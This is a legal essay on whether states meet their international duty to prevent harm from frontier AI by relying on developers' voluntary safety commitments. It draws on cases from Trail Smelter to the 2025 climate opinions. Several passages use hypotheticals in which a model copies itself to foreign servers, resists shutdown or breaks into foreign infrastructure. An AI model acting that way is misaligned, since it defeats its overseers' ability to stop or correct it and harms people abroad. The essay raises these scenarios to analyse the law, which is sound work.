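# Can a State Meet Its Duty to Prevent AI Harm by Relying on Voluntary Industry Commitments?

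## What are a state's prevention duty and a voluntary AI safety commitment?

Under international law, the prevention duty requires a state to try to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states or to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The duty covers private business as well as government projects, so a state may have to answer for letting a privately owned factory or mine on its territory cause such harm.

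A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that builds AI systems, such as a promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. No law compels the company to make the promise or to keep it. A government that worries about the most capable AI systems can legislate for them or rely on such promises. No court has decided whether relying on them meets the prevention duty, so any answer has to start from cases about other dangers. The two cases that lawyers still cite first are about a smelter and a minefield.

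### Trail Smelter: fumes from a private plant

The *Trail smelter case* (1941), the arbitration text published by the United Nations, describes a Canadian company that smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. Its sulphur dioxide fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. In a 1935 treaty between the two countries, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments left the rest to three arbitrators. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties.

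The lasting part of the case is the 1941 decision on what the smelter must do in future. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution and had been shown none on water pollution, so they relied on United States Supreme Court decisions in similar disputes between American states, including a suit by Georgia over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. They concluded from those decisions that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to injure another by fumes, when the consequences are serious and the proof is clear and convincing.

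The important word for private industry is "permit". The fumes came from a company's plant, but the arbitrators still held Canada responsible under international law and told its government to make sure the company ran the smelter properly.

The tribunal also controlled the company's methods. During a trial period that ran until 1940, two scientists it had appointed could order monitoring equipment, demand regular reports and direct how the smelter ran. The tribunal found no damage in Washington between October 1937 and October 1940, but it thought damage might return without some control over the plant, so it imposed a lasting regime.

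The award gives only limited support to the view that a state may not let an industry police itself. The two governments had asked the tribunal, by treaty, what regime the smelter should follow. In the same treaty, Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage, and it never disputed the general principle. The case is good evidence that a government is responsible for what it permits, but much weaker evidence of what a government must do about a private risk when it has signed no agreement.

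### Corfu Channel: a danger the state knew about

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ), lists forty-five dead and forty-two wounded. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states.

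In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Albania had laid the mines, colluded with Yugoslavia to have them laid, or at least known of them. The court set aside the first theory for lack of evidence and found the second unproven. It never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it found that Albania had known of them.

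The Court held that control over territory does not by itself prove that a government knew, or should have known, what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because a victim state usually cannot investigate inside another state's borders, the Court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The circumstantial evidence in this case was extensive. Albania kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent at least two hours in those waters. The Court also sent its experts to the coast, where they ran a small, blacked-out motor ship past a monastery on a moonless night, and observers at the monastery both saw and heard it.

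Albania therefore knew about the minefield. Its lookouts reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing to warn the ships. The Court held Albania responsible for these "grave omissions" and found that it owed compensation. It relied on the principle that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

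It is unclear how far the word "knowingly" limits the duty. Penelope Ridings, a member of the United Nations' International Law Commission, points out in a 2024 paper (Ridings, in *La diligence due en droit international*) that the French text of the judgment has no equivalent for the word. A government that never looked for harm therefore has a better excuse under the English wording than under the French.

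### Why a state answers for its own inaction

None of this makes a company's conduct the state's conduct. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, set two conditions for an internationally wrongful act. The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that it legally counts as the state's own, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. The Commission wrote that the conduct may be "an action or omission".

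Private conduct normally fails the first condition. In its commentary, the International Law Commission explained that excluding such conduct limits a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The exception is when people act under the direction, instigation or control of state organs.

The Commission illustrates this with the Tellini case of 1923. Attackers on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, referred the legal questions to a panel of jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. In other words, the state is responsible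 for its own neglect rather than for the murder itself.

The same reasoning carries over to an AI company whose system does damage abroad. Building the system was the company's act. If the government could have required precautions and did not, that omission was the government's own, and an injured state could complain of it without showing that the company was secretly an arm of the state. (The Trail Smelter arbitrators wrote more loosely, and held Canada responsible for "the conduct of the Trail Smelter". The treaty helps to explain that. In the Commission's later terms, it is cleaner to put the case as one about what Canada allowed.)

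An omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act, though, so everything turns on how much the prevention duty requires.

### Due diligence, and where the duty comes from

A state meets its duty to prevent harm by exercising due diligence, which means making the effort that the risk calls for. Suppose that two states each have a chemical plant on the same river. One licenses its plant, inspects it and makes the owner fix any problems the inspectors find. The other has never inspected its plant. If an accident at either plant poisoned the water downstream, the first state would have a serious defence and the second would have almost none.

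*Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists the factors that affect how much effort a state must make: what it knows of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the likelihood and severity of the harm, and the vulnerability of the people the duty protects. Where the possible harm is grave, likely or irreversible, courts apply a more demanding standard called stringent due diligence.

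Even a demanding standard does not require a state to eliminate all risk. The Trail Smelter arbitrators cited a Swiss dispute in which the canton of Soleure sued its neighbour Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. The Swiss federal court first stopped the shooting, then let it resume once Argovia had completed its planned improvements, although some danger remained. The court thought Soleure went too far in asking for all danger to be removed.

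Lawyers call the prevention duty an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. A surgeon has an obligation of conduct, because she must operate carefully but cannot promise a cure. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon has an obligation of result and breaches it if he is late, however hard he tried. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, applies this distinction to prevention: a state is not responsible merely because harm occurred, but it is responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power. A government that left useful measures unused therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it meant well.

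That document is an advisory opinion, a court's answer to a legal question from a body authorized to ask it. The United Nations General Assembly put the question in March 2023, and the Court replied in July 2025. There was no defendant, and the judges declined to determine whether any particular state had broken the law. An advisory opinion carries great authority, but it does not bind states as a judgment does. The Corfu Channel judgment, for example, obliged Albania to pay compensation.

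The prevention duty is part of customary international law, the rules that bind states, even without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The Court applied another customary rule in Corfu Channel, where Albania had insisted that foreign warships needed its permission to use the strait. The Court held that custom allows warships in peacetime to pass through a strait joining two parts of the high seas without the coastal state's permission, as long as the passage is innocent. Custom matters for AI because a customary duty can apply to a technology that no treaty mentions.

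### Frontier AI and the promises of its developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The old cases apply least easily to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a model with access to its developer's computers might copy itself onto rented machines in three other countries and keep running there after staff try to shut it down. This differs from misuse, where a person directs the system towards a harmful end. It also differs from Trail, where the fumes had been crossing the border for years and scientists could measure them, and from Corfu, where the mines were already in the water.

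Developers have responded to such risks with voluntary commitments. The most developed kind is the safety framework, a company's own document stating which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A typical clause might commit the company to strengthening its security and adding safeguards before release if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Where only the framework applies, the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it can also rewrite the framework.

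That arrangement is self-regulation, in which the industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Film ratings in the United States work this way. The industry's association runs the system, and no federal law requires studios to submit films for rating.

In co-regulation, the industry still writes the rules, but the state makes them binding, supervises them or enforces them. In British television advertising, for example, an industry committee writes the code, the public regulator Ofcom approves it, and broadcasters must follow it as a condition of their licences. Under binding regulation, at the far end of the range, the state imposes the requirements, supervises compliance and imposes consequences for breaches. A restaurant, for example, must meet hygiene law whether or not its owner promised to, and an inspector who finds a serious danger can have the kitchen closed.

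An arrangement's position on this scale depends more on who can require compliance with a rule than on what the rule contains. If a developer published a strict safety framework and followed it fully, that would still be self-regulation. If a legislature then required the developer to follow the same framework and gave a public body the power to check, the arrangement would become co-regulation. This change matters for the prevention duty because the state has changed its own conduct, and its compliance with the duty is judged by that conduct.

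Ridings offers some support for applying that test to AI at all. She lists AI development among the newer fields where due diligence is relevant, but she also writes that the nature, scope and content of the duty remain poorly defined. She had a reason to stress the gaps, since she was proposing that the Commission study the subject, but the absence of any ruling on AI supports her view.

Voluntary commitments may well be useful. A company that tests its models carefully because it promised to is safer than one that does not test them, and a government may reasonably take that into account. The legal question, however, is whether a state has made enough effort to satisfy due diligence if it knows of a serious risk from frontier AI on its territory and requires nothing of developers beyond what they have chosen to promise.

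## What have international courts required of states whose companies create the risk?

The Trail Smelter arbitrators set rules for one smelter, and the judges in Corfu Channel faulted Albania for failing to give a warning. Neither tribunal explained what a government must ordinarily do about a private industry. International courts have answered much of that question since 2010, in six rulings about a pulp mill, deep-sea mining, coral reefs and climate change.

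Two of the six decisions settled disputes between states, and the other four are advisory opinions. A duty to legislate that comes from a treaty's wording binds only the parties to that treaty, so it also matters whether a court was interpreting a treaty or describing customary law.

### A pulp mill on the River Uruguay

Uruguay authorized the company Botnia to build a pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on the river it shares with Argentina. Argentina took Uruguay to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and blamed the mill for, among other things, an algal bloom in February 2009. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the ICJ (2010) applied a 1975 treaty under which the two countries manage the river through a joint commission.

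Article 41 of the treaty obliges both countries to prevent pollution "by prescribing appropriate rules" and taking appropriate measures. It also forbids them to relax their technical requirements or reduce their penalties. The Court concluded that each government had to make rules in its own legal system, separately from anything the joint commission did. The Court didn't need a theory of due diligence to reach this conclusion because the treaty already contained the duty.

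The Court added that once a state has adopted rules, due diligence also requires "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over public and private operators, such as monitoring what they do. A government with good regulations would therefore still be responsible if it failed to take all appropriate steps to enforce them against a company.

Argentina argued that the treaty imposed an obligation of result, so that harmful pollution was itself a breach. The Court held instead that a duty to adopt and enforce regulations is an obligation of conduct.

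Uruguay's conduct met the Court's standard. It had a water-quality decree from 1979, had attached conditions to the mill's authorization, and told the Court that it required the plant to meet best-available-technology standards. Argentina also had to prove its case, since the Court refused to shift the burden of proof because of a precautionary approach. Nobody had shown that the mill's discharges exceeded the joint commission's limits, so the Court could not find a violation. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that the judges examined both sides' factual evidence in detail before rejecting the pollution claims.

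The rules Uruguay applied were not especially strong. The journalist Diana Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, thought the ruling showed most clearly how weak the pollution rules were on the 508 kilometres of river the two countries share. So a state can apparently satisfy due diligence with modest rules, as long as it applies them and its opponent cannot prove a failure. The case is much less helpful to a state with no rules.

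The Court's main contribution on custom was to say that general international law may now require a state to assess an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border. The assessment must come before the project begins, and monitoring must continue afterwards, but each state decides what the assessment contains. The sentence about vigilance was an interpretation of Article 41 rather than custom, though later courts have quoted it as a description of due diligence in general.

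### Why a contract was not enough for seabed mining

In Pulp Mills, the court did not say whether a state could control a company by means other than law. That question arose within a year, over deep-seabed mining.

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") only with a state's sponsorship and under a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's Council asked a specialised chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what legal obligations a sponsoring state has. The chamber replied unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

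The Convention gives the sponsor a responsibility "to ensure" that the company complies with the mining rules. The chamber read this as a duty of due diligence. It explained that treaties often use "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to blame a state for every private violation but unsatisfactory to excuse the state merely because the conduct was private.

The chamber said that a sponsor cannot meet that duty just by signing a contract with the company, mainly because of one sentence in Annex III to the Convention. Under Article 4(4) of that annex, a sponsor is not liable for damage its contractor causes if the sponsor has adopted laws and regulations, and taken administrative measures, that are "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance by persons under its jurisdiction". The chamber took this to mean that laws and administrative measures are both necessary.

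The chamber also gave reasons that depend less on the wording. Only the company could invoke a contract's obligations against the sponsoring state. If the contract is secret, outsiders also cannot verify that the state has done anything. Later in the opinion, the chamber added that making the company's obligations enforceable is "inherent" in the state's due diligence.

Unlike a contract, a voluntary commitment does not bind the company that makes it. If a contract is not enough to meet a state's duty, it is hard to see how a promise that nobody can enforce would be.

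The chamber's reasoning under Article 4(4) is hard to apply outside seabed mining, because the clause specifically names laws and regulations, and a state in another kind of dispute would reply that it never agreed to such a clause. The remark about enforceability is easier to apply elsewhere because the chamber derived it from due diligence itself, though it was still speaking only of sponsored contractors.

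The chamber declined to give specific advice on what each sponsoring state's laws should contain because it considered policy choices a matter for governments, though it took note of German and Czech legislation on seabed mining. Each state still had to choose its measures reasonably and in good faith. It also had to keep them under review, because measures that are diligent enough at one time may not be enough once knowledge improves.

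### Rules without enforcement in the South China Sea

The Philippines brought the next case against China under the same Convention, and China did not take part. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the award from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, deals partly with damage to coral reefs. Chinese fishermen had harvested endangered marine species despite China's rules protecting them, and the tribunal held China in breach because it had not enforced those rules. The ICJ had described this kind of failure in Pulp Mills but had not found one there. The duty again came from a treaty, here the Convention's articles on protecting the marine environment.

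The Philippines had also complained about fishing with explosives and cyanide. The tribunal made no finding on this complaint because the record contained little evidence of either practice over the previous decade, and the tribunal thought China might have taken measures against them.

The tribunal also checked China's official assurances against independent evidence. China had built artificial islands on seven reefs, creating about 12.8 million square metres of land, and its officials spoke of a "high standard of environmental protection". The tribunal collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists, invited China to comment, and had independent experts compare the claims with satellite and aerial images. The experts found little indication of effective mitigation. The case concerned China's own construction work, not a private firm's, but a government that defended itself with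 a company's assurances could expect judges to test them in much the same way.

### The 2024 climate opinion and the "national system"

In May 2024 the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave an advisory opinion on greenhouse gas emissions at the request of a group of small island states. ITLOS (2024) classed the emissions as marine pollution, so states must take all necessary measures against them under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

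The tribunal said that due diligence requires a state to set up a national system, including "legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism", to regulate the activities in question, and to be vigilant enough to make that system work. It quoted the Pulp Mills sentence on vigilance in support. It added that the duty is particularly relevant when private persons or companies carry out most of the activity, as they do with greenhouse gas emissions.

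The tribunal applied a stringent standard of due diligence because reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, showed a high risk of severe harm to the sea. It said the standard can be stricter still when pollution affects other states. Even a state with few resources must do whatever it can. Governments may not wait for conclusive science, because a state that disregards a risk fails in due diligence even if there is insufficient evidence of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

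The tribunal said that due diligence is an objective standard that can be highly demanding, and rejected the idea that it is a soft one that depends largely on each state's discretion. This is compatible with what the seabed chamber said about policy choices, because a court can find a government's measures inadequate even if the government was free to choose them.

The tribunal rejected some participants' argument that a state does enough under the Convention by complying with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty in which each party sets its own national contribution. It said that the two treaties impose separate obligations, and that complying with one does not by itself satisfy the other.

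For parties to the Convention, the duty to legislate does not depend on due diligence. Articles 207 and 212 provide that states "shall adopt laws and regulations" against marine pollution from land and through the atmosphere. Article 211 requires the same for ships, and a state's rules for ships under its flag must have at least the same effect as generally accepted international rules. Articles 213 and 222 require states to enforce their laws on land-based and atmospheric pollution. A party with no legislation on these sources would breach the Convention even if all its companies had promised to behave well. But these articles cover only pollution of the sea, so a state that suffers another kind of harm cannot rely on them.

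The passage on the national system has a broader basis than the articles that require legislation. The tribunal presented it as the meaning of due diligence before turning to those articles, and observed that the Convention's rule on cross-border pollution closely resembles the general principle of harm prevention. Another court could therefore use the passage outside the law of the sea, and the ICJ soon did.

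### How the ICJ carried the formula into custom

The ITLOS judges dealt with what states must do but not with the legal consequences of a breach, as the international law blog EJIL: Talk! noted in *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*. Fourteen months later, the ICJ's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) covered both.

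The ICJ referred twice to a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, but in different terms. Under the Paris Agreement, each party must pursue domestic measures aimed at the national contribution it has declared, and the Court said these measures "may include" such a system. Under customary law, a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The Court said this means that states "must" put such a system in place, and it quoted the ITLOS passage.

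Custom is firmer than the treaty, most likely because a party to the Paris Agreement is working towards its own target and has some choice about how to reach it, whereas the customary duty concerns harm to others. But the judges may have attached no importance to the difference.

The paragraph that follows is narrower. It begins by limiting itself to climate change, and says that the rules must regulate the conduct of both public and private operators and come with effective enforcement and monitoring. The sentence with "must" has no such limit, although it appears in a discussion of harm to the environment. (Whether the same duty covers AI systems is a separate question.)

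The ICJ also expects a diligent state to actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and to use readily available technology that can deal with the risk, with some allowance for cost. The state must also take account of current standards, which may come from non-binding norms, including recommended technical practices. Such norms can therefore help show how much a state should have done, but the Court did not say that they could replace the state's own rules.

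The Court reasoned about emissions by private companies much as the International Law Commission had about private conduct in general. It focused on the state's own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence". The Court gave the example of a state that does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions, so failing to pass a law can itself be the wrongful omission.

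Such an omission can be wrongful before any damage occurs. The Court said that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, whether or not the act causes harm. An injured state that claims reparation must also show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its injury. The seabed chamber took a similar view in 2011, holding that customary law governs a sponsoring state's failure that causes no damage, although liability under the Convention requires damage.

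The Court also said that a state that joins the climate treaties and complies with them probably complies in substance with its customary duties, while a state that has not joined must show that its policies and practices conform to customary law. A state that stays out of a treaty therefore still has a duty to prevent harm, and may have more to prove.

### The Inter-American Court's more detailed list

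The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave its own advisory opinion on climate change three weeks before the ICJ did. According to Harro van Asselt, a professor of climate law at Cambridge, the Inter-American judges went well beyond the ICJ on companies (*The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025).

The judges found that companies have their own obligations and responsibilities regarding climate change. They said states' laws should require companies to disclose their emissions and to identify and address climate impacts along their whole value chain, including emissions abroad. States should also adopt rules against greenwashing (false or inflated environmental claims) and against lobbying that undermines climate action. States should more strictly supervise companies whose activities create more risk, and the judges singled out fossil fuel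 producers and agro-industrial firms.

The point about greenwashing is the most closely related to voluntary commitments. Under it, the state should police a company's public claims about its own conduct, which is different from relying on them.

This opinion rests on human rights law, above all the American Convention on Human Rights, and comes from a regional court. It is therefore weaker evidence than the ICJ's opinion of what customary international law requires of every state. Outside that region, it is mainly useful as an example of how specifically a court can spell out the duty to regulate companies.

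### A test of four elements

The sentence that ITLOS wrote and the ICJ repeated can be used as a four-part test: legislation, administrative procedures, an enforcement mechanism, and vigilance in applying them. No court has set it out as a checklist, but the earlier rulings show why each part is included.

Suppose a country hosts a dozen private laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. Its legislation would be an act that forbids such work without adequate containment. The seabed chamber explained that a state needs legislation because administrative measures and contracts alone cannot enforce all of a company's obligations.

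Under administrative procedures, a public body would receive applications, assess the risks of planned experiments and monitor the laboratories. Without these procedures, no official would know which laboratories the act applied to. ITLOS included monitoring and the assessment of planned activities among the measures that may be necessary, and in Pulp Mills the ICJ held that due diligence includes an assessment before the project starts.

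An enforcement mechanism lets the state compel an unwilling laboratory to comply. ITLOS read "enforce" broadly, to cover inspection, administrative guidance, investigation, prosecution and court proceedings. A health ministry that could only write letters to a leaking laboratory would probably not have such a mechanism, no matter how good its information was.

Vigilance concerns how officials apply the rules and use their powers. If a country's inspectors had every power they needed but had not visited a laboratory in six years, the country would satisfy the first three elements and fail the fourth. China lost on this point over its protection of endangered species. Uruguay did enough, because it had a decree and permit conditions in place and nobody could show that the mill exceeded the limits.

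The test has a firmer basis in treaties than in customary law. Pulp Mills, the seabed opinion, the South China Sea award and ITLOS's 2024 opinion all applied treaty duties. The main authority for a customary duty is three paragraphs of the ICJ's 2025 opinion: 281 on the national system, 282 on regulating private operators, and 428 on the failure to regulate. That opinion drew on consistent earlier rulings, but it is advisory and concerned the environment.

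Both courts spoke of a system "necessary to regulate the activities in question". A state that relies on industry promises could argue that legislation was not necessary in its case, because it was free to choose its own means. That argument would not be easy to make, since the courts' wording lists legislation as part of the system.

### What the climate opinions did not decide

Neither climate opinion ruled specifically on voluntary commitments, and no state appeared before either court to defend a policy of relying on company pledges to limit emissions.

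Such pledges were common by then. Van Asselt cites Oxford University's Net Zero Tracker, which found that net zero targets covered 65% of the annual revenue of the world's 2,000 largest companies. He also notes that many of the targets lacked credible plans or interim goals. The ICJ still described a duty to regulate private operators by law. This suggests that promises may not be enough, but the court was not asked to decide that question and did not do so.

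The ICJ also left the content of the duty open. Van Asselt writes in Völkerrechtsblog that it confirmed that states must regulate companies and enforce the rules, and can be responsible if they fail to, but did not specify what the regulation must contain. He thinks it was always unrealistic to expect detailed instructions. More guidance on the climate may follow, since IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) reports that a fourth request for an advisory opinion was pending before the African Court in August 2026.

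IGSD, an environmental institute, sums up the three existing opinions by saying that climate action is not a choice left to the "whim and discretion of States". That is right about whether a state must act, but less helpful on how much law is enough. A state that has passed no legislation on a serious cross-border risk from its companies will struggle to meet the first element of the test. A state is in a better position if its statute at least requires companies to publish their own safety plans and lets a regulator penalise companies that break them, but none of the six rulings settles whether that is enough.

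## Does the duty cover AI systems that escape human control?

Courts' due diligence requirements matter for frontier AI only if the duty to prevent harm covers it, and no court has held that it does. Lawyers could argue for coverage from the Corfu Channel rule against a state knowingly letting its territory be used to violate other states' rights, the customary rule on environmental harm, or the human right to life. Courts developed all three for other dangers, and at least one part of each fits an escaped AI system poorly.

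### The Corfu Channel rule

The Corfu Channel rule is useful for AI mainly because it isn't limited to mines or the sea. Coco and Dias (2024) apply it directly to AI in *'Handle with Care'*. They read it as a duty to take all necessary steps against harmful acts that a state knows, or should know, are coming from its territory. Private persons may commit these acts, and the acts need not break international law themselves.

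If a model escaped from a developer's data centre and broke into a foreign electricity company's computers, the government of the developer's country could object that nobody had used its territory, since no person intended the break-in and a program cannot commit an act in law. Corfu Channel partly answers this objection. The judges held Albania responsible without finding out who laid the mines, so the culprit's identity mattered much less than what the government knew. But someone had laid them, and a tribunal would have to go further to treat a runaway program's behaviour as an act.

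The knowledge requirement is the bigger problem. Coco and Dias argue that AI is well known to fail in situations it was not trained for, so a state should know that harm may follow when a company uses a system in that way. Their example is a company using facial recognition software abroad on an ethnic group whose members the software was never trained to recognise. The argument works for a specific failure that people have seen before, but it is too broad for loss of control. AI models encounter unfamiliar situations every day, so the argument would mean that every government knows of every failure in advance, whereas Albania knew of a particular minefield in a particular channel.

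The rule is therefore strongest once something has gone wrong. If a developer told its government on Monday that a model had copied itself onto servers abroad, and the government did not warn the countries concerned until Thursday, the comparison with Albania would be close. The rule gives much less support to the argument that the government should have acted a year earlier. Coco and Dias themselves accept that a state breaches the rule only when an act contrary to another state's rights occurs.

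### The environmental rule and its physical limit

The customary rule on environmental harm doesn't have this timing problem. The ICJ said in its climate opinion that the duty arises from a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has happened yet. But the Court was discussing harm to the environment.

Some states told the Court that the duty covered only direct cross-border harm, and that climate change was too global and cumulative to count. The Court disagreed. It relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had described a general obligation to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. It also held that the duty applies even when the harm has many scattered sources. Harm from a model that spread through data centres in a dozen countries would therefore not fall outside the duty just because it took a complicated path.

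The Court has also described the environment broadly, as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health" of human beings. An escaped system that caused a chemical release or spread an engineered virus would harm the environment in that sense, but one that emptied bank accounts or scrambled a country's tax records would not.

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary, covers all lawful activities that risk causing significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences" (Article 1). The Commission meant this to include harm to people and property as well as the environment. It decided against listing dangerous activities, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make the list out of date. It also included what it called ultra-hazardous activities, which rarely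 cause harm but can cause grave harm when they do. Apart from the word "physical", the articles' wording strongly supports applying them to frontier AI.

The word "physical" excludes some cases. If an escaped model cut the power to a foreign hospital and patients died, the harm would plainly be physical, but the deaths might not count as a physical consequence of running a data centre, because the cause crossed the border as data. Deleted pension records would not be physical harm on any ordinary reading.

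Coco and Dias reply that the Commission adopted the limit for practical reasons and that customary law is broader. They quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the topic to ecology "or to any other subcategory of activities involving the physical uses of territory". This is good evidence against a limit to the environment, but not against the limit to physical harm, because he was still describing physical uses of territory.

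They also cite practice on non-physical losses: revenue lost when states draw a boundary, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. But anxiety and relocation both follow from a physical danger. Their other examples are treaties, including a 1936 convention against broadcasts that incite war. Treaties bind only their parties, and a sceptic could ask why states needed one if custom already covered the harm. The case for a duty to prevent purely digital harm is weak.

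The 2001 articles are not themselves binding, and they had not become a treaty by July 2015, according to the International Law Commission's record of the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. They do count as evidence of what customary international law requires, and the ICJ cited them in 2025 on how much care to expect of a wealthy state.

In their 2021 chapter, Coco and Dias thought a state breaches the rule only after harm has occurred and the state of origin has failed to pay compensation. That is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's later view that a failure of diligence can be wrongful even without damage, which suits loss of control much better. The International Law Commission preferred prevention because compensation often cannot restore what existed before an accident, and an AI system that nobody can switch off is an extreme case of this problem.

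### What the dispute over cyberspace adds

A government could object that states have accepted a duty of prevention only for the environment. Its best evidence would be that states have not accepted one for cyberattacks, which, like escaped AI systems, cross borders as data and often come from private computers. If states believed in a general duty to stop harm leaving their territory, they should have accepted it for cyberattacks too.

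Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands as states that have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. But in national statements that a United Nations expert group collected in 2021, the United States said it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation of due diligence. Britain said there was not yet enough state practice for a specific customary rule in cyberspace, and pointed out that states had called the idea a non-binding norm. The American position is especially awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

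Coco and Dias answer that this dispute is largely about labels. In their view, due diligence is a standard found in a "patchwork" of separate obligations, and a general obligation applies to new technology unless something excludes it. States have agreed, for example, that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons, without waiting for separate customary rules to develop.

The ICJ reasoned in much the same way about the climate. It applied the general rule on environmental harm without asking whether states had accepted a special customary rule on greenhouse gases. But the climate is part of the environment, whereas a tribunal would have to extend the rule to a new field to cover much of the harm that AI might cause.

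The disagreement is over whether states have one general duty, with environmental law as its best-developed example, or several separate duties that they accept one at a time. For deaths, injuries and damaged property, the general duty has the better support. Corfu Channel was about dead sailors and damaged ships, and the judges called the obligation a general and well-recognised principle decades before most environmental treaties existed. For stolen data and financial losses, the objection from cyberspace is much harder to answer.

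### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid much of this argument by starting from human rights. They argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. They base the right on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and regional treaties, and also regard it as customary law.

The right to life includes a ban on arbitrary killing, but the ban binds the state's own agents and so does little about private developers. States must also protect life from dangers they did not create, and Druzin and colleagues base their case on this duty. The danger need not come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, and the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has applied it to disease and pollution. The duty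 therefore does not depend on whether a program can commit an act.

The European Court also requires states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities and to make practical safety measures compulsory, which is close to a description of binding regulation.

The danger of an AI system escaping may not be certain enough to trigger the duty. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. In 1997, Swiss residents who objected to a power station's licence lost because they could not show that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. Someone who fears that an AI model will escape sometime in the next few years would have much the same problem proving the danger.

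Druzin and colleagues think later decisions have relaxed this test. The Human Rights Committee now speaks of "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. When Torres Strait Islanders filed a complaint against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from sea level rise that were ten to fifteen years away. The European Court has also applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes without requiring an immediate threat.

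These examples do not fully support the argument. The Committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The waste site and the reservoir were known hazards, and it was known who lived near them. The Committee expressly endorsed a precautionary approach only when discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Applying these decisions to AI is reasonable, but it goes beyond what was decided.

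It is also unclear whether the duty covers harm to people in other countries. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible to people abroad for damage from activities on its territory. They say this clearly covers AI. That may be true in Latin America, but in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others.

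Druzin and colleagues also see a practical advantage, because human rights bodies can already hear complaints, so AI cases would not need a new court. This helps most in Europe. The United States has ratified the Covenant but not the protocol that lets individuals complain under it, and it is not a party to the American Convention on Human Rights. For now, the right to life is a better argument for people who live in the country where a developer operates than for people in other countries.

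### How much care the risk would call for

If a tribunal applied the prevention duty, it would next have to decide how much effort to expect from the state. ITLOS and the ICJ gave a general rule in their climate opinions. ITLOS said that risk depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The ICJ adopted this and added that the standard becomes more demanding as either one rises.

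A worked illustration shows why severity can outweigh probability. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Activity | Yearly chance of an accident | Damage if it happens | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 1 in 10 | $20 million | $2 million |
| AI developer | 1 in 10,000 | $200 billion | $20 million |

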